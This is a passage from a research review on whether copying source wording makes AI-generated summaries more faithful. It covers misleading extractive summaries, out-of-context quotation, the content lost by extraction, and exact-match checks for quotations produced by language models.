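Long and colleagues also used these answers to train small models. They paired answers to the same question and trained the models to prefer the one that copied more, using only 365 questions. On FaithEval, where a correct answer has to follow the false passage, the trained models answered correctly 89% to 93% of the time, 12 to 25 percentage points more than the best competing method.

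That lead overstates what copying achieved. Of the 365 training questions, 241 came from FaithEval, although the researchers tested on FaithEval's other 759 questions. Where they knew the correct answer, they also attached it to the best copied response and wrong answers to the other copied responses, so the models learned which answers were right as well as how to copy. ConFiQA is a fairer test because the researchers did not train on it. On its three sets of questions with false passages, their version of Llama 3 beat the other methods not trained on ConFiQA by 5 to 9 points. Training also raised average accuracy on questions with accurate passages from 90.3% to 95.7%.

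To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers then ran each one with and without the passage and compared its internal states for words in the passage with those for words it favored from memory. Training had considerably changed the states for words favored from memory but had barely changed those for words in the passage. They infer that the models had become less confident in their memory, not better at reading the passage. This fits the earlier evidence that some errors in reworded text come from writing what is familiar, and that training can reduce them.

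### Evidence from summaries

The closest recent experiment on summaries is *BLooP*, which added a bonus for copied word pairs. The bonus clearly reduced new wording, but it was uncertain whether it improved faithfulness. Llama's summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles contained 4.0% of the new words in the human summaries without the bonus and 2.0% with it. For new word pairs, the share fell from 3.5% to 1.5%. *BLooP* argues that the copying is selective, because a slightly larger share of the remaining new wording matched the human summaries, but for single words that share rose only from 4.8% to 4.9%.

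Comparisons between models can show the opposite of the tradeoff. *SAUCE* (2026) tested four language models on summaries of conversations translated into English. GPT-4o had the highest faithfulness score, while Mistral 7B and DeepSeek-R1 kept more of the source's wording and were more prone to hallucination. As with BERTSUM and the pointer-generator, a stronger model can reword more and make fewer errors than a weaker one, even if each would make fewer errors by copying more.

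No 2026 study appears to measure both copying and faithfulness in summaries by the strongest current models. Some new work on abstractiveness still uses much older systems. Katwe and colleagues, for example, tested BART, DistilBart, Pegasus and a small version of mT5, and had no human judgements of faithfulness to check their "hallucination risk" against.

The missing experiment would not be difficult. In *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model summarize one CNN/DailyMail article 100 times with the same instructions. The summaries' similarity in meaning to the human-written one ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 is the highest possible score. A model's summaries of a single text therefore vary considerably by chance, and probably also in how much they copy. Researchers could measure the copying in each summary, have people judge its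 faithfulness, and compare only summaries of the same text by the same model with the same instructions. This would not force the model away from the words it would otherwise use. Researchers would have to leave unsupported words out of the measure of copying.

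## Can a summary made only of copied text mislead?

A summary made only of sentences copied from the source can still leave its reader with a false belief, because part of a sentence's meaning comes from the sentences around it, and an extractive summary drops most of those. To measure how often this happens, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people check 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 extractive systems from the same 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. They found at least one problem in 484 summaries (30.3%). Some studies report a similar error rate for abstractive summaries, but the two rates measure very different things.

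### Five kinds of problem

The annotators were two of the researchers and two computer science undergraduates who did research on language processing. Two of them labeled each summary separately and then compared notes. They looked for five kinds of problem:

| Problem | What goes wrong | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect reference | A word such as "he" or "that" points to something different from what it meant in the article | 3.9% |
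| Incomplete reference | Such a word points to nothing in the summary, or could point to several things | 15.4% |
| Incorrect link | A word such as "but", or a piece of a sentence, attaches to the wrong text and suggests a connection that the article does not make | 1.1% |
| Incomplete link | The text that it should attach to is missing | 10.7% |
| Other misleading selection | The choice of sentences gives a wrong impression in some other way | 4.9% |

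The shares add up to more than 30.3% because some summaries had several problems.

An article about trash on Mount Everest opens by reporting that most climbers who try to reach the summit fail. It then says that they leave behind thousands of pounds of trash. "That's why" a team from the Indian army plans to climb the mountain and bring down at least 4,000 kilograms of waste. One system copied the opening sentence and the "That's why" sentence but skipped the trash in between, so in its summary the army seems to be going up because most climbers fail.

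Another system copies pieces of sentences. Further down, the article reports that more than 200 climbers have died trying to climb the peak, and that the Indian expedition isn't the first attempt to clean it up. The system put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash". Both pieces are in the article, but a reader of the summary will think that more than 200 people died collecting trash. A third system began its summary with "But they do leave their trash", so the reader cannot tell who "they" are or what the "but" contrasts with.

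An example of the fifth kind is a summary of a story about a steak-eating contest. Molly Schuyler, who weighed 124 pounds, easily beat teams of football players and wrestlers. The summary copied three sentences, which introduced the football players and wrestlers, reported that the contest "wasn't even close", and added, "That's more than 13 pounds of steak, not counting the sides." It never mentions Schuyler, so the men seem to have won.

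### How serious the problems are

Under Zhang, Wan and Bansal's definitions, only incorrect references and incorrect links make a summary state something the article does not imply. The annotators found incorrect references in 63 summaries and incorrect links in 18, so between 3.9% and 5.1% of all summaries had at least one of these problems, depending on how many had both. The researchers consider the other three kinds of problem less severe because they leave the reader with an ambiguous or slanted account.

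For comparison, they cite Cao and colleagues, who found that the source did not support about 30% of abstractive CNN/DailyMail summaries, and Pagnoni and colleagues, who found errors in about 42%. The fairer figure to compare with the 30% is about 5%. Using 30.3% instead would suggest that copying does not make summaries more faithful. Even the fairer comparison is rough, because better abstractive systems have since appeared and abstractive summaries can have all five problems too. A proper test would have the same annotators apply the five labels to both kinds of summary.

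The line between severe and mild problems is also less clear than the definitions suggest. One article said that early news reports had called the Busby girls the first all-female quintuplets born in the US, then corrected the claim because another set had been born in Texas in 1959. A system copied only "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets". The researchers give this as an example of an incomplete link, because the words "born in the U.S." are missing. But the system also cut the attribution to early news reports and the correction, so the summary states as fact a claim the article rejects. The steak summary is also borderline, since "That's" referred in the article to what Schuyler ate. Misleading selection was the most subjective label. At least one annotator saw it in 149 summaries, but both saw it in only 79, and only those 79 count toward the 4.9%.

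Whether readers can notice the problem may matter more to them. A reader who sees "he" with no one it could refer to can tell that something is missing and open the source. Incorrect references, incorrect links and misleading selections are harder to notice because they usually read smoothly. Together they affected at most 160 summaries, or 10%. The study did not test what readers came to believe, so we can't tell from it how many would have been misled.

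### Where the cuts fall

All 16 systems only copied text, so they would score about the same on a measure such as coverage, but their problems varied widely. Taking the article's first three sentences was the safest method, with an average of 0.05 kinds of problem per summary. These sentences are consecutive and have nothing before them, so their references and links nearly always survive. Density, which rises with long copied passages, would reflect this difference.

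The two worst systems were oracles that use the human-written summary to pick the parts of the article that share the most wording with it. The one that picked whole sentences averaged 0.63 kinds of problem per summary, and the one that picked pieces of sentences averaged 1.04. Without these two, the share of summaries with a problem would be between 23% and 29%, so they do not account for the overall result.

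The oracles' poor showing is a problem for the field because researchers often rank summarization systems by how much wording their summaries share with human ones, and the oracles come first by a wide margin on that measure. Among the usable systems, the newest, Histruct+ (2022), averaged 0.30 kinds of problem, more than several older ones.

These sixteen systems all kept the copied text in its original order. Long and colleagues told language models to pick sentences and rearrange them, which removed that safeguard. The sixteen systems date from 2022 or earlier, and their results don't show how often such language models make errors. The problem also occurs outside news. In a small check of 23 oracle summaries of texts from PubMed, a biomedical collection, the researchers found three incorrect references or links and six incomplete ones.

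### Why automatic checks miss these problems

Zhang, Wan and Bansal compared the scores of five existing metrics with how many kinds of problem people had found in each summary. BERTScore, which compares words in context, had the highest correlation, at 0.37. QuestEval reached 0.17, FactCC 0.11 and DAE 0.05, while ROUGE, which counts wording shared with the human summary, was at about zero.

FactCC can miss these problems because every unaltered source sentence in its training data was labeled faithful. DAE can miss them because it checks only within sentences, and the problems arise between sentences. People who judge one sentence at a time, as Dreyer and colleagues' workers did, may miss them for the same reason.

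Some of the evidence for copying therefore overstates how faithful it makes summaries, though probably not by much. About 5% of extractive summaries had an incorrect reference or link, while the Gigaword models that copied least and most differed in faithfulness by 17 points. Gigaword's sources are also single sentences, so there are few ways to join copied text wrongly.

To detect the problems, the researchers built a metric called ExtEval, which adds up four checks:

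- For incorrect references, a program groups all the words that refer to the same thing, once in the article and once in the summary. ExtEval flags a word whose group has changed.
- For incomplete references, it flags a pronoun or a phrase such as "the company" if this is the summary's first mention of something that the article had introduced earlier.
- For links, it flags a word such as "but" or "meanwhile" if the neighboring sentence it needs is missing, and a piece of a sentence if the piece before it is missing. This check cannot tell an incorrect link from an incomplete one.
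- For slant, it measures how far the summary's average sentiment, from negative to positive, differs from the article's.

The first three checks each give 0 or 1, and the last gives a number between 0 and 1. The total had a correlation of 0.54 with the human count, clearly better than the older metrics. The separate checks work best on problems that a reader can see, with correlations of 0.61 for incomplete links and 0.48 for incomplete references. The correlation was 0.25 for incorrect references, and 0.14 between the sentiment check and misleading selection. ExtEval was right in 28 of the 32 cases where it flagged an incorrect reference, but it missed more than half of the roughly 60 that people had found. Its correlation with another project's human ratings of four extractive systems was only 0.10 to 0.16.

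A summary that drops a condition can pass all four checks. "The committee approved the budget on Monday", copied from the sentence about the six-month budget, has no pronouns or linking words, begins where the original sentence begins, and is neutral in tone. ExtEval would detect almost no errors in it.

Evaluators based on large language models can at least look for such problems. *FineSurE* (2024) gives a model a list of error types that includes pronouns with a wrong or missing reference and faulty links between statements. It also instructs the model to find the exact quote in the source that confirms each summary sentence. A copied sentence always has such a quote, so the model could approve it without checking what it means in the summary.

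### Quotations outside summarization

People misled others by quoting them out of context, often on purpose, long before there were summarization systems. *Wrenching from Context* (Walton and Macagno, 2009) analyzes twenty cases of misrepresented statements. In the 1996 US presidential campaign, a Republican press aide quoted the Democrat Al Gore as saying that "there is no proven link between smoking and lung cancer". Gore had spoken those words in a television interview, but he was describing what some tobacco company scientists would claim "with a straight face", and he went on to say that smoking does cause lung cancer.

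In another of their cases, a participant in an online discussion quoted the biologist Thomas Huxley on what is "all that is essential to Agnosticism". In Huxley's text, the phrase refers to the previous sentence, where he writes that it is wrong to claim certainty without evidence. The participant left that sentence out, so the phrase seemed to refer to the sentence after it. Zhang, Wan and Bansal would call this an incorrect reference.

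Such examples show that an accurate quotation can reverse a speaker's meaning, but we can't infer from them how often this happens, because Walton and Macagno chose them to illustrate a fallacy. Matthew McGlone, who called the practice "contextomy", reported in 2005 that it can still affect people after they see the quotation in its original context. If so, linking to the source only partly solves the problem, because some readers who follow the link will keep their first impression.

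Quotation marks may make copied text more misleading. Song, Song and colleagues (2023) note in *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* that readers take quotation marks as a sign of reliability, although headline writers often use a speaker's words in a way that changes their meaning. They count a headline quotation as contextomized if its meaning matches no quotation in the article, even if the wording wasn't copied accurately.

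True text can also mislead language models when it does not apply to the question. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) took questions that models answered correctly unaided, then gave the models a true passage about a different person, time or place. The models switched to a particular wrong answer in 29.3% of cases, compared with 75.4% when the passage was false but about the right subject. Adding a passage with the correct answer nearly removed the effect of the true but irrelevant passage, but false passages still misled the models in 21.0% of cases. The study tested question answering, and its passages were not extracts from a longer text, but it suggests that models recover well once they have the right context.

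### Restoring the context, and what it costs

Replacing a pronoun is the smallest repair. One summary reported that North Korea had demanded the release of a cargo ship and its crew, and then that "They will soon be sent back to North Korea", where "They" seems to include the ship. Zhang, Wan and Bansal wrote a program that replaces a pronoun like this with the article's first mention of the person or thing it refers to. Here it changed "They" to "the crew members'", which added two words and a stray apostrophe. It correctly repaired 16 of the 28 cases they tried, so someone would still have to check the results. The repaired sentence is also no longer an exact copy, and in a quotation the new words would need square brackets.

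The "that" in "That's why" refers to a whole statement, so a name can't replace it and the summary has to copy the neighboring text as well. In the Everest example, the two missing sentences would lengthen the two sentences around them from 54 words to 65, or by a fifth. For the steak contest, the missing 24-word sentence about Schuyler would lengthen a 59-word summary by about 40%. Adding "but only for the first six months" would double the committee's seven words. Fallacy Files' *Quoting Out of Context* says that the shorter a passage is, the more its context contributes to its meaning, so the shortest quotations tend to need the most added text relative to their length.

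A fixed rule, such as always copying the preceding sentence too, would roughly double the length of a summary made of scattered sentences, and would sometimes fail anyway. In the Everest article, for example, the sentence before "That's why" is "Thousands of pounds of it", in which "it" also refers to something earlier.

Marking the cuts takes almost no space. Zhang, Wan and Bansal treated each summary as continuous text but acknowledged that some people would read extracted sentences independently. Visible breaks would encourage readers to do so. Dots in the middle of a sentence are too weak for this, since "More than 200 climbers have died … to clean up the trash" still falsely suggests that the climbers died cleaning up trash. Putting the two pieces on separate lines would work better. Marks also don't protect against a slanted selection. Walton and Macagno describe a newspaper quotation,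 with its cuts marked by dots, in which Barack Obama said he had "become a symbol" of America's return to its best traditions. According to his campaign, the full remark was that the crowds' enthusiasm was "not about me at all".

A system can also avoid many of the problems by copying whole sentences instead of pieces, and consecutive sentences instead of scattered ones. But it then has less choice about what to include, and uses some of the summary's length on sentences it would otherwise have skipped. Copying the first three sentences works well for news because journalists put the main points first, but in a long report or an AI system's plan, the most important point may come near the end.

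## How much does a summary lose by copying instead of rewording?

Under a fixed length limit, restoring a quotation's context leaves less room for other content. Copying already uses space poorly, because a copied sentence keeps all its detail and covers only one place in the source. A new sentence can state what many source sentences have in common. If fifty sentences of an annual report each record the closing of one shop, a writer can replace them with "The company closed fifty shops." An extract can do this only if the source already contains such a sentence.

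### The arithmetic of extracts

A 100,000-word source whose sentences average 20 words has 5,000 sentences. A 500-word extract has room for 25 of them, or 0.5%.

Copying phrases instead of whole sentences raises that number. An extract that takes 10 words from each sentence can draw on 50 sentences (1%), and one that takes 5 words from each can draw on 100 (2%). Short pieces usually need a few words to join them, and at two joining words per piece, there is room for 71 five-word pieces instead of 100. Shorter pieces also lose more of their context, which is why Zhang, Wan and Bansal found more problems in extracts made of pieces than in those made of whole sentences.

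These percentages exaggerate the loss, because texts are repetitive and writers often include sentences that sum up their points. Measuring how much an extract leaves out requires comparing good extracts with freely written summaries.

### The best extracts people could make

In *HEXTAC* (Genest, Lapalme and Yousfi-Monod, 2009), five computer scientists with experience in summarization made 88 summaries for the Text Analysis Conference, a yearly comparison of language systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each summary covered a set of news articles on one topic and could contain only whole, unedited sentences from them, up to 100 words in total. The summarizers picked three to five sentences out of an average of 232, which took them about 20 minutes per summary.

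The conference's assessors scored the extracts, summaries that people had written freely, and summaries by automatic systems. The content score measures how many facts from a set of human-written summaries appear in the summary being scored, with more weight for facts that several writers included. The other two scores are on a ten-point scale. Half of the summaries were updates, which had to avoid repeating earlier news.

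| | Content | Linguistic quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free human summaries, standard | 0.683 | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| Human extracts, standard | 0.352 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Best automatic score, standard | 0.383 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Free human summaries, update | 0.606 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| Human extracts, update | 0.324 | 7.3 | 6.1 |
| Best automatic score, update | 0.307 | 5.9 | 5.0 |

At the same length of 100 words, the extracts conveyed only a little over half as much content as the free summaries, but they lost much less in linguistic quality. Genest, Lapalme and Yousfi-Monod (2010) reported in a follow-up that the extracts also beat all 52 automatic systems overall, although they only about matched the best systems on content.

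Genest and colleagues call the result a "soft" upper bound because better extracts probably existed. When two people extracted from the same articles, only about 15% of the sentences one picked were also picked by the other. The five people's average content scores ranged from 0.278 to 0.392, and the person who scored highest on content scored lowest on linguistic quality. Even 0.392 is far below the scores of people who could write freely.

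The extractors' complaints help explain the gap. They couldn't delete a word or two to make a sentence fit, and they had to leave out some informative sentences because a pronoun would have referred to nothing in the summary. Many topics asked for a list of related events or opinions, but each sentence in the articles gave only one, so a copied list needed a whole sentence for each item.

Genest and colleagues conclude that pure extraction "will never come close" to free summarization. Their figures support this for summaries made of whole sentences and limited to 100 words. A longer limit, which they did not test, might narrow the gap. Oracle summaries computed by a program are a poor substitute for this kind of study because the program doesn't check whether the result makes sense.

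### How professionals cut and paste

Even when people are free to use their own words, they copy much of a summary from the article, mostly in fragments. Jing (2002), in *Using Hidden Markov Modeling to Decompose Human-Written Summaries*, used a program to trace each phrase of 300 professional summaries of telecommunications news back to the article. Of the 1,642 summary sentences, 42% came from a single article sentence, 36% from two or three, and 3% from more than three. The writers composed the remaining 19% from scratch, which Jing defines as taking no more than half of the words from the article.

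Professionals shorten the sentences they reuse, by an average of 44.2% across the 500 that Jing and McKeown examined in *Cut and Paste Based Text Summarization*. In one example, a 32-word sentence about the V-chip, a device that lets parents block television programs, became 18 words. The writer dropped the description of the chip as "new and potentially revolutionary" and the news that it would arrive the following year.

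Shortening sentences by 44% makes room for about 1.8 times as many, so the human extracts, which averaged 3.9 sentences, could hold about seven. If the extra sentences were as informative as the first ones, the content score for standard summaries would rise from 0.352 to about 0.63, close to the free writers' 0.683. This estimate is optimistic, because people pick the best sentences first and the 44% figure comes from different articles. Still, it suggests that much of what whole-sentence extracts lose on news comes from unneeded words within sentences, and less from being unable to generalize.

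For the 100,000-word source, the same trimming would raise the share of sentences represented from 0.5% to only 0.9%. Covering more than that requires generalization, which also loses information. In another example from Jing, a writer replaced a 19-word description of a proposed law with "legislation to protect children's privacy on-line". The new phrase is a third as long, but it omits that websites would need parents' consent before collecting children's personal information.

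Jing and McKeown also built a program that trims and merges extracted sentences. It shortened 60 extracts by 41% on average, and people's ratings rose from 4.2 to 7.9 out of 10 for conciseness and from 3.9 to 6.1 for coherence. The evaluation did not measure faithfulness, although merging sentences is a common source of error.

### Deleting words and rewording at the same length

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares rewording with a different kind of copying, in which programs delete the words they score as least informative and keep the rest. Both methods shortened 300 sections from companies' quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls to between 4% and 5% of their length. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the reworded versions as bullet points. Two other language models then judged from each version whether the company's outlook was good, bad or neutral.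 The table shows how often that judgement differed from the one based on the full text.

| What the judging model read | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full text a second time | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Reworded version | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Reworded version, with instructions to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Words deleted by LongLLMLingua | 43.0% | 40.8% |
| Words deleted by LLMLingua | 49.8% | 59.7% |

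Deleting words changed the judgement more often than rewording did. This is only weak evidence about quotation, because deletion at this rate leaves fragments that are hard to read, and a smaller model chose the deletions. A version made of whole sentences would have been a fairer comparison, but Lee and colleagues did not include one.

The reworded versions also lost a lot, mostly the same kinds of facts as the extracts. In the filings, caveats, comparisons and other qualifying facts made up 25% of the facts in the source but only 9% in the ordinary reworded version. Adding the missing qualifications back to versions that had changed the judgement restored the original judgement in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% for adding the same number of other facts. A reworded summary can therefore mislead by dropping conditions even when every statement in it is accurate, just as an extract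 can.

### Does condensing more cause more errors?

A summary can be much shorter than its source and still copy its wording, or reword the source without shortening it much. *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured both compression and copying in summaries of unpublished short stories. Llama 2 copied least, with a coverage of 66%. Claude 2.1 had a coverage of 74% but condensed most, to about an eleventh of the story's length.

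To isolate the effect of compression, researchers would have one model summarize the same texts under several length limits, then measure both unsupported content and copying. Comparing different models does not work well because their summaries differ in length, as *FaithBench* (2024) notes. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to change summary length from inside a single model, but its human evaluators rated only conciseness and informativeness. They found shorter summaries more concise and slightly less informative.

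In the closest study, *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found more unsupported content in longer summaries. They had four models write short summaries of 100 to 200 words and long ones of up to 30% of the source's length. They then divided each summary into five equal parts and scored how well the source supported each part. For three models, support fell toward the end, and it fell further in long summaries. In Llama 3.1's long summaries of 8,000-token texts, the score dropped from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. The fourth model, Mistral, showed no consistent decline.

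Part of that decline may come from the scoring, which compares each fact with one passage of the source at a time, so a closing remark that correctly draws on several passages would score low. But the summarizing method also matters. When Llama summarized a 7,000-token text in sections and then merged the results, the score for the last part rose from 0.64 to 0.75.

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, found that shorter summaries can also contain a larger share of errors. They asked five models to list the points that several documents made on a topic, and then only the points that the documents shared. The second request produced shorter lists, but the share of wrong items rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. The second task was also harder. Most of the wrong items were irrelevant or not shared by the documents, and few were invented.

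Very compact rewriting seems to lose fine detail. *Telegraph English* (2026) describes a method that rewrites text in symbols and abbreviations. Of 4,081 questions about facts, a small model answered 187 correctly from the original but wrongly from the rewritten text. The passages behind those 187 questions had shrunk to 53% of their original length on average, compared with 58.5% for all passages. The heavier compression may not have caused the errors, because passages full of dates and conditions may be both easier to abbreviate and easier to get wrong. In one legal text, the rewriting shortened a deadline of "30 calendar days" after written notice to "30D", so a reader could no longer tell whether it meant calendar days or business days.

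The evidence on compression is therefore limited and mixed. A tighter length limit forces a system to leave out more, including qualifications, but none of these studies establishes that it makes the remaining statements less faithful.

### Choosing among generated sentences

A system can keep some of the safety of selection without limiting itself to the source's own sentences. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, let a model write the sentences and a separate program choose among them:

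1. The model writes 12 summaries of the same source.
2. The program splits them into sentences and removes exact duplicates.
3. It scores each sentence for relevance, by the wording it shares with the source, and for faithfulness, with the automatic metric MiniCheck. It also scores how similar each pair of sentences is.
4. It chooses a set of sentences within the limit.
5. It puts them in the order of the source passages they most resemble.

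In its general form, the fourth step looks for the set with the highest value of

total = sum of the sentences' scores − α × sum of the similarities between chosen pairs

where a sentence's score combines relevance and faithfulness, and α sets the penalty for repetition. Suppose that three sentences score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, that α is 0.5, and that the limit is two sentences. If the first two have a similarity of 0.9, together they are worth 1.7 − 0.45 = 1.25. If the first and third have a similarity of 0.1, they are worth 1.5 − 0.05 = 1.45, so the program prefers them. The main version replaces the subtraction with a determinant, a quantity that shrinks toward zero when two chosen sentences are nearly alike.

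The next table compares ordinary PRIMERA summaries with selected ones on Multi-News. PRIMERA is a model built to summarize several documents at once. A summary counts as fully supported if FaithLens, an automatic judge not used in the selection, accepts every sentence.

| Sentences allowed | Ordinary: average words | Ordinary: fully supported | Selected: average words | Selected: fully supported |
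|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 | 81.0% | 51 | 96.0% |
| 3 | 75 | 75.7% | 72 | 93.7% |
| 4 | 93 | 71.1% | 93 | 91.2% |
| 5 | 103 | 67.4% | 114 | 88.3% |

Selection improved support at every sentence limit, and the gain did not come from writing less, since the two kinds of summary were equally long at four sentences. Longer summaries were less often fully supported, but they also had more sentences that could be unsupported. Among ordinary summaries, 81.0% were fully supported at two sentences and 67.4% at five. If errors are independent, about 90% of single sentences were supported at the two-sentence limit and about 92% at the five-sentence limit, so single sentences did not become less reliable as the limit grew.

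The loss of content is harder to measure. Overlap with the human-written summaries, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 37.3 to 32.8 for PRIMERA on Multi-News, and from 35.3 to 22.9 for a Llama model on CNN/DailyMail. The selected summaries may have left out important facts, or only worded them differently. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs on CNN/DailyMail, student annotators rated the selected summaries higher for relevance, at 4.3 out of 5 against 3.7, and marginally lower for coherence. Only one student judged each pair, and none compared summaries on Multi-News, where selection helped faithfulness most. The program also cannot recover a fact that all 12 summaries omitted, or write a new sentence to cover several that don't fit.

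Wang and colleagues do not report how much of the selected sentences is copied from the source. The relevance score is higher for sentences that share wording with the source, and automatic faithfulness metrics tend to give copied text higher scores, so the program may often choose the candidates that reword least. Part of the gain in faithfulness could therefore come from copying.

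## What does an exact quotation guarantee, and does it help the reader?

Copying takes up more of a summary's space than rewording, but a program can check copied text. If a summary makes its claims in marked, word-for-word quotations joined by a few other words, the program can search the source for each quotation and reject any that does not occur there. This exact-match check involves no judgement about meaning, unlike the measures of faithfulness described so far.

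### Three ways to secure exact wording

The simplest way is to ask a language model for quotations and run the check afterwards. If a quotation fails, the program can delete it, flag it or ask the model for another. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, asked GPT-4 to answer questions in word-for-word quotations and used a program to match these to the sources. They generated each answer ten times and kept the version with the fewest unquoted words. On average, quotations made up 82% of the words in the final answers and were 14.5 words long.

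A quotation check can allow some differences from the source. The one in *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accepts quotations that differ in capitalization or minor symbols, or that have an ellipsis in the middle. Small formatting differences rarely matter, but an ellipsis can change the meaning. If a source says "This drug is not safe for children", then "This drug is … safe for children" will pass any check that only looks for the two pieces in the right order. A model may also join separate passages without marking the gap. *TimeStampEval* (2025) reports that GPT-5, when asked for the last three sentences of a speaker's passage, once returned text joined from separate places. Each piece would pass the check on its own, so the program has to test the quotation as a whole.

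A second way is to make misquotation impossible while the model is writing. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) does this with GopherCite, a question-answering system built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model. GopherCite writes a claim, then the title of a web page, then a quotation from that page, with special marks around each. Once the model opens a quotation, the program allows only words that continue a passage of the page. For example, one page described Scooby-Doo with the words "This Saturday-morning cartoon series". If the model has quoted the first three words, the next has to be "series", even if the model gives "show" a higher probability. Without this restriction, the trained model produced perfect quotations only about 75% of the time.

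The third way is for the model to return the numbers of sentences in the source instead of writing quotations, and for a program to copy those sentences into the answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe one such system, LongCite, whose models cite sentences by number. The program can reject a number that matches no sentence, but if the model picks an irrelevant sentence, the program will still copy it exactly. The model also has to quote whole sentences unless the program numbers smaller units.

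### How often unchecked systems misquote

The best-known figures on faulty quotes come from news organizations. In *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news, and its journalists reviewed the answers. The BBC reported that 13% of the quotes taken from its articles were either altered or missing from the article cited. It calculated this by dividing the eight faulty quotes its journalists found by the 62 responses that contained BBC quotes, rather than by the total number of quotes. If some responses contained several quotes, the share of quotes that were faulty was below 13%.

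Some of the changes were small. After the singer Liam Payne died, his family remembered his "kind, funny and brave soul". Perplexity changed "funny" to "loving" and made a few other changes to the quotation. The altered version loses little information, but it is not what the family said.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) published a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the same four assistants in 14 languages. The BBC and EBU found significant problems with direct quotes in 12% of the 1,053 responses that included quotes. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often.

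Some of these errors changed the meaning. A German article quoted the European Parliament as saying that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". In Perplexity's version, the criteria "remain unmet". An exact-match check would have caught that error, but it would not have caught every error in the study. For example, ChatGPT attributed the words "balanced and fair", about a minerals deal, to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The cited article contained those words, but a minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, had said them.

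Newer models quote more accurately when they are given the source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave fourteen models sections of four medical guidelines, asked them 222 questions, and told them to attach a quotation to every claim. Eleven attached at least one accurate quotation to more than 90% of their claims. The accuracy check allowed for minor formatting differences and ellipses. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed it, compared with 69% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

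*VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, found a similar spread. The excerpts quoted by Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the source exactly 93% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5.4 and 42% for Mistral Small 4. GPT-5.4's rate rose to 93% under a looser check that allowed ellipses. Most of the remaining mismatches were formatting differences or faithful paraphrases. A failed exact-match check is therefore weak evidence that a model invented the excerpt, although a paraphrase in quotation marks is still a misquotation.

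*GRACE* (2026) tested two small models on questions about Canadian law, and both produced substantially more untraceable quotations when they quoted from memory than when they had the statute.

These rates are hard to compare with the broadcasters' 12%. The assistants had to find their own sources on the web, the journalists counted misattributed quotes as errors, and a response with more quotes is more likely to contain a bad one.

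A language model is a poor substitute for the exact-match check. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could detect legal citations after researchers had swapped the cited page for another page of the same case. GPT-5 caught 55.5% of them. Most of the altered examples contained a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were nowhere on the cited page, so a simple text search would have caught the error. Telling GPT-5 to look for the quoted words raised its detection rate to 68.8%, but false alarms rose from 11.6% to 16.9%.

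### What the check establishes

For a quotation q and a source S, the exact-match check has one condition:

q passes if q occurs as an unbroken run of characters in S

Checking that a quotation is exact does not test whether it supports the summary's claim. The same quotation passes whether the summary uses it to support a claim, the opposite claim or something unrelated. The check also excludes the text around the quotation in both the source and the summary.

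*Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) states the limits in both directions. Its grounding rate for a small model that quotes from aviation safety narratives is:

grounding rate = exact matches ÷ quotations generated × 100

An exact match lets the reader trace the quoted words to the source, but those words may not support the conclusion drawn from them. Content can still be faithful when its quotation fails to match. The match rate also excludes claims without a quotation, so a model could score 100% by quoting one harmless phrase and leaving everything else unsupported.

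An experiment by Menick and colleagues shows that the choice of passage matters a great deal. They took questions with known correct answers and paired each answer with different text from Wikipedia. Raters then judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quoted evidence convinced them that the whole answer was true.

| Evidence shown with the correct answer | Judged plausible and supported |
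|---|---|
| A random sentence from the article | 3.5% |
| The article's first sentence | 19.1% |
| The sentence with the most similar wording | 51.3% |
| A passage chosen by a person | 83.5% |

An exact-match check would give all four kinds of evidence a perfect score. The first three are single sentences and the last is usually a paragraph, so some of the final increase may come from length. Forcing a model to quote exactly also does not make it choose good passages. Menick and colleagues gave a few examples to Gopher, a model that had not been trained for this task, and restricted its quotations to exact text. Raters accepted 20.7% of its answers to questions that needed an explanation. They accepted 42.1% when Gopher wrote only the answer and a program picked the passages with the most similar wording.

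Training on human judgements helped much more. Menick and colleagues trained a second model to predict which answers and quotations raters would prefer, then used it to pick the best of many candidates. This raised the share of accepted answers to short factual questions from 50.4% to 80.0%. On questions that needed an explanation, the best version of GopherCite reached 66.9%. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions on which its answers scored lowest, acceptance rose to more than 90% on the factual questions and more than 80% on those needing an explanation.

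Current models have the same difficulty. In the study of medical guidelines, a language model saw only the question, a claim and the claim's quotations, and judged whether the quotations were enough to support the claim. The last column of this table shows the result after the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations.

| Model | Claims with an accurate quotation | Claims fully supported by it | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
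|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
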